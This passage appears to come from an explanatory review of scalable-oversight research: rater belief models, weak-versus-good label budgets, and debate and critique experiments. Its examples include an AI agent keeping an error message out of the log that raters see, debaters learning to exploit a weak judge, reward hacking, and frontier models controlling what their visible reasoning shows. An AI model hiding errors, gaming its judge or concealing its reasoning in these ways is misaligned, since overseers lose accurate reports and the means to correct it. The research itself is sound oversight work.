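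The belief model led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy cases, where there is no ambiguity. The researchers attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck, because other returns would also have fitted the labels. They also construct an example in which some returns that fit the labels lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

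A real developer would know the rater's beliefs only approximately. If the ambiguity is zero and the error in the belief model is small enough, the error in the fitted returns has an upper limit:

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

The bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers, and ρ is the largest possible error in the belief model. The factor Q becomes large when the beliefs nearly leave an ambiguity.

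The NumPy example shows why Q matters. If the rater's trust is 90% and the developer assumes 95%, the fitted value of a silent success is 5.7 points instead of 6. If the trust is 10% and the developer assumes 15%, the fitted value is 4.3. A success with verbose logging is worth 5, so the developer would select verbose logging, although default logging is better. The same error of five percentage points does more harm when the rater thinks success is unlikely.

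### From whole runs to features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* models raters as forming beliefs about features, such as a security hole in a program, rather than about whole runs. A rater's score for an output is the sum of the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they value it.

The paper describes a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat their approval as a reward for grasping the ball rather than for holding the hand in front of it.

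Suppose a rater values valid code at +3 and a security hole at −10. They miss the hole in program X and score it 3. If they have never noticed a hole, their scores contain no information about how they value holes, and a reward function that gives 10 points for each hole fits the scores as well as one that matches the rater's true values. If they notice a hole in program Y and score it −7, the developer can infer that a hole is worth −10 and correct the score for X to −7. The developer can therefore correct for missed holes if the rater catches others and the developer knows which ones the rater missed.

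A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features a rater has in mind, so the paper's main relaxation is belief model covering. One belief model covers another if, for any values the rater might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and the rater's scores. For example, a rater may think only of "security holes" while the developer's model distinguishes database attacks from memory errors. The developer's model covers the rater's because it can give both kinds of hole the same value and add them together. If a covering model has no ambiguity, the developer can use it to recover the true return without knowing the rater's features.

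Covering can increase the ambiguity. If the rater has noticed database attacks but never a memory error, the labels determine the value of "security holes" in the rater's model but not the value of memory errors in the developer's model. If there is good reason to think the rater values both kinds of security hole equally, the developer can remove this ambiguity by requiring them to have the same value. The paper gives a similar example with a robot hand and a button on a small grid, where the developer assumes the rater doesn't care which way round the scene is.

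As a practical approach, the paper proposes using the internal activations of a capable AI model as the features. A developer would first fit a weighted sum of these activations to the raters' labels while the model processes each output as a rater would. They would then apply the same weights while the model processes everything that happened. There are several suggestions for the first step:

- If raters simply lack some of the material, show the model only what they saw.
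- If raters see the material but do not fully understand it, prompt or train the model to think like a typical rater.
- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model, which may miss the same things as the raters.

When material is missing, the procedure differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in the reward model's input during fitting. For the CUDA logs, the developer would give the reward model only the log during fitting and the agent's full list of commands afterwards.

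The paper includes no experiments, so the proposal remains speculative. It depends on the activations representing what raters care about in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A prompt to think like a rater might change the model's answers without changing its internal activations in the right way. The theoretical guarantee assumes numerical scores, and it can fail with preference labels, which give only differences, unless the total strength of the features is the same for every output.

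### Dividing a budget between cheap and good labels

Developers can avoid modelling raters' beliefs by paying for full review of some outputs and using cheap labels for the rest. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested how best to divide a fixed budget between good and weak labels. They priced the good labels, which were a benchmark's correct answers, at $1 each and the weak ones, which came from a small language model, at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the weak labels, then on the good ones, and measured how accurately it answered two-choice questions about common sense and short texts.

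| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best when the budget was too small to buy enough good ones to train the model, while buying only good labels worked best with a large budget. At $257, the best mix was about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with roughly half the money spent on each. By then, the model had learned most of what it could from weak labels, and another dollar spent on good labels improved it more than one spent on weak labels.

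Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels for the questions the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. At a cost of $257, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% without this selection, a difference within the margin of error. Choosing uncertain preference pairs makes more sense for full review than for ordinary labelling, because reviewers can see differences that hurried raters miss.

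These results may not hold for human preference labels. A small model's errors may not resemble those of people who all overlook the same thing. Training on weak labels from such people would give the model a bias that the good labels would then have to reverse. The best mix of weak and good labels also depends on the model. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on exam questions after training on about ten good labels, which left little room for weak labels to improve it.

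### Debate, consultancy and critiques

Raters may not need to read everything if someone else can point out what matters. Researchers have tried using AI models for this as part of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate without help. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer. In a critique, a model assesses someone else's output and usually lists its faults.

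Many early experiments hid the source text from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which two debaters read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments. In a review of the results, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates did not help judges in 2022, but that debate outperformed consultancy by 2023, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in 2024.

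Debate helped less when judges could read the story themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer from this that debaters had helped partly by finding the relevant passages, not only by improving the judge's reasoning. Debate may therefore be better at making up for missing material than for a judge's lack of skill.

Elasky and colleagues tested the second problem with AI judges that could see the whole task and answer. A stronger model wrote a program or answered a logic puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The researchers' scoring gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

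Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is a gain in sensitivity, since a stricter criterion alone would have made them reject more correct answers too. On programming tasks, a critic could help by giving an input that made the program fail. For Program B in the opening example, that would be a file in which refunds exceed sales every day.

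Debate had no detectable effect in the other two pairings. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked answers much less often once it had read the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish that these were the causes. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

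Carro and colleagues tested people as well as AI judges. Participants answered a question about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 50%.

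| Judges and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's answers, but only 53 of the 92 people in the main debate group were right afterwards, which is not clearly better than guessing. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, about 61% were right before any discussion, and the discussion did not improve accuracy further. Keeping only answers given with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75%, but left just 28% of the answers.

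The results for AI judges give a reason not to replace people with weaker models. Debate helped one of the judges in the table, had no clear effect on another and made the smallest one much worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that was alone in having the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a copy that was alone in having a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time.

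Training on the results of debates could have different effects from using debate only to judge answers. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback did. Reward hacking is when a model gets high scores without doing the task well.

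### What each approach costs and assumes

A belief model lets developers keep using cheap labels and adds little cost per label. But developers have to know what happened, what raters thought happened, and whether the labels leave an ambiguity. To find out what raters missed, they will usually need full reviews of at least some outputs.

Full review requires fewer assumptions but more of the rater's time. Xing shows that when errors are only noise, information grows with the square of the attention multiplier β. By that rough measure, a review that takes five times as long provides more information per hour if it raises β by a factor of more than √5, or about 2.2. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, gives 25 times as much information for five times the work. Longer reviews can be even more valuable when short ones share a bias, though even the long code reviews in the study by McAleese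 and colleagues missed many bugs.

Debates and critiques can save reading time. Carro and colleagues used debates of at most 600 words, far shorter than the stories in the earlier experiments. But these methods work only if the AI models have the information the rater lacks and the rater can check their claims. A critic that reads the same CUDA log as the rater cannot find an error message that the agent kept out of the log, so it would need to see the commands the agent ran.

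Even a full record may leave out how a model reached its answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A reviewer can still run a finished program on a file full of refunds, but it is harder to find out whether the model had detected the error. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.
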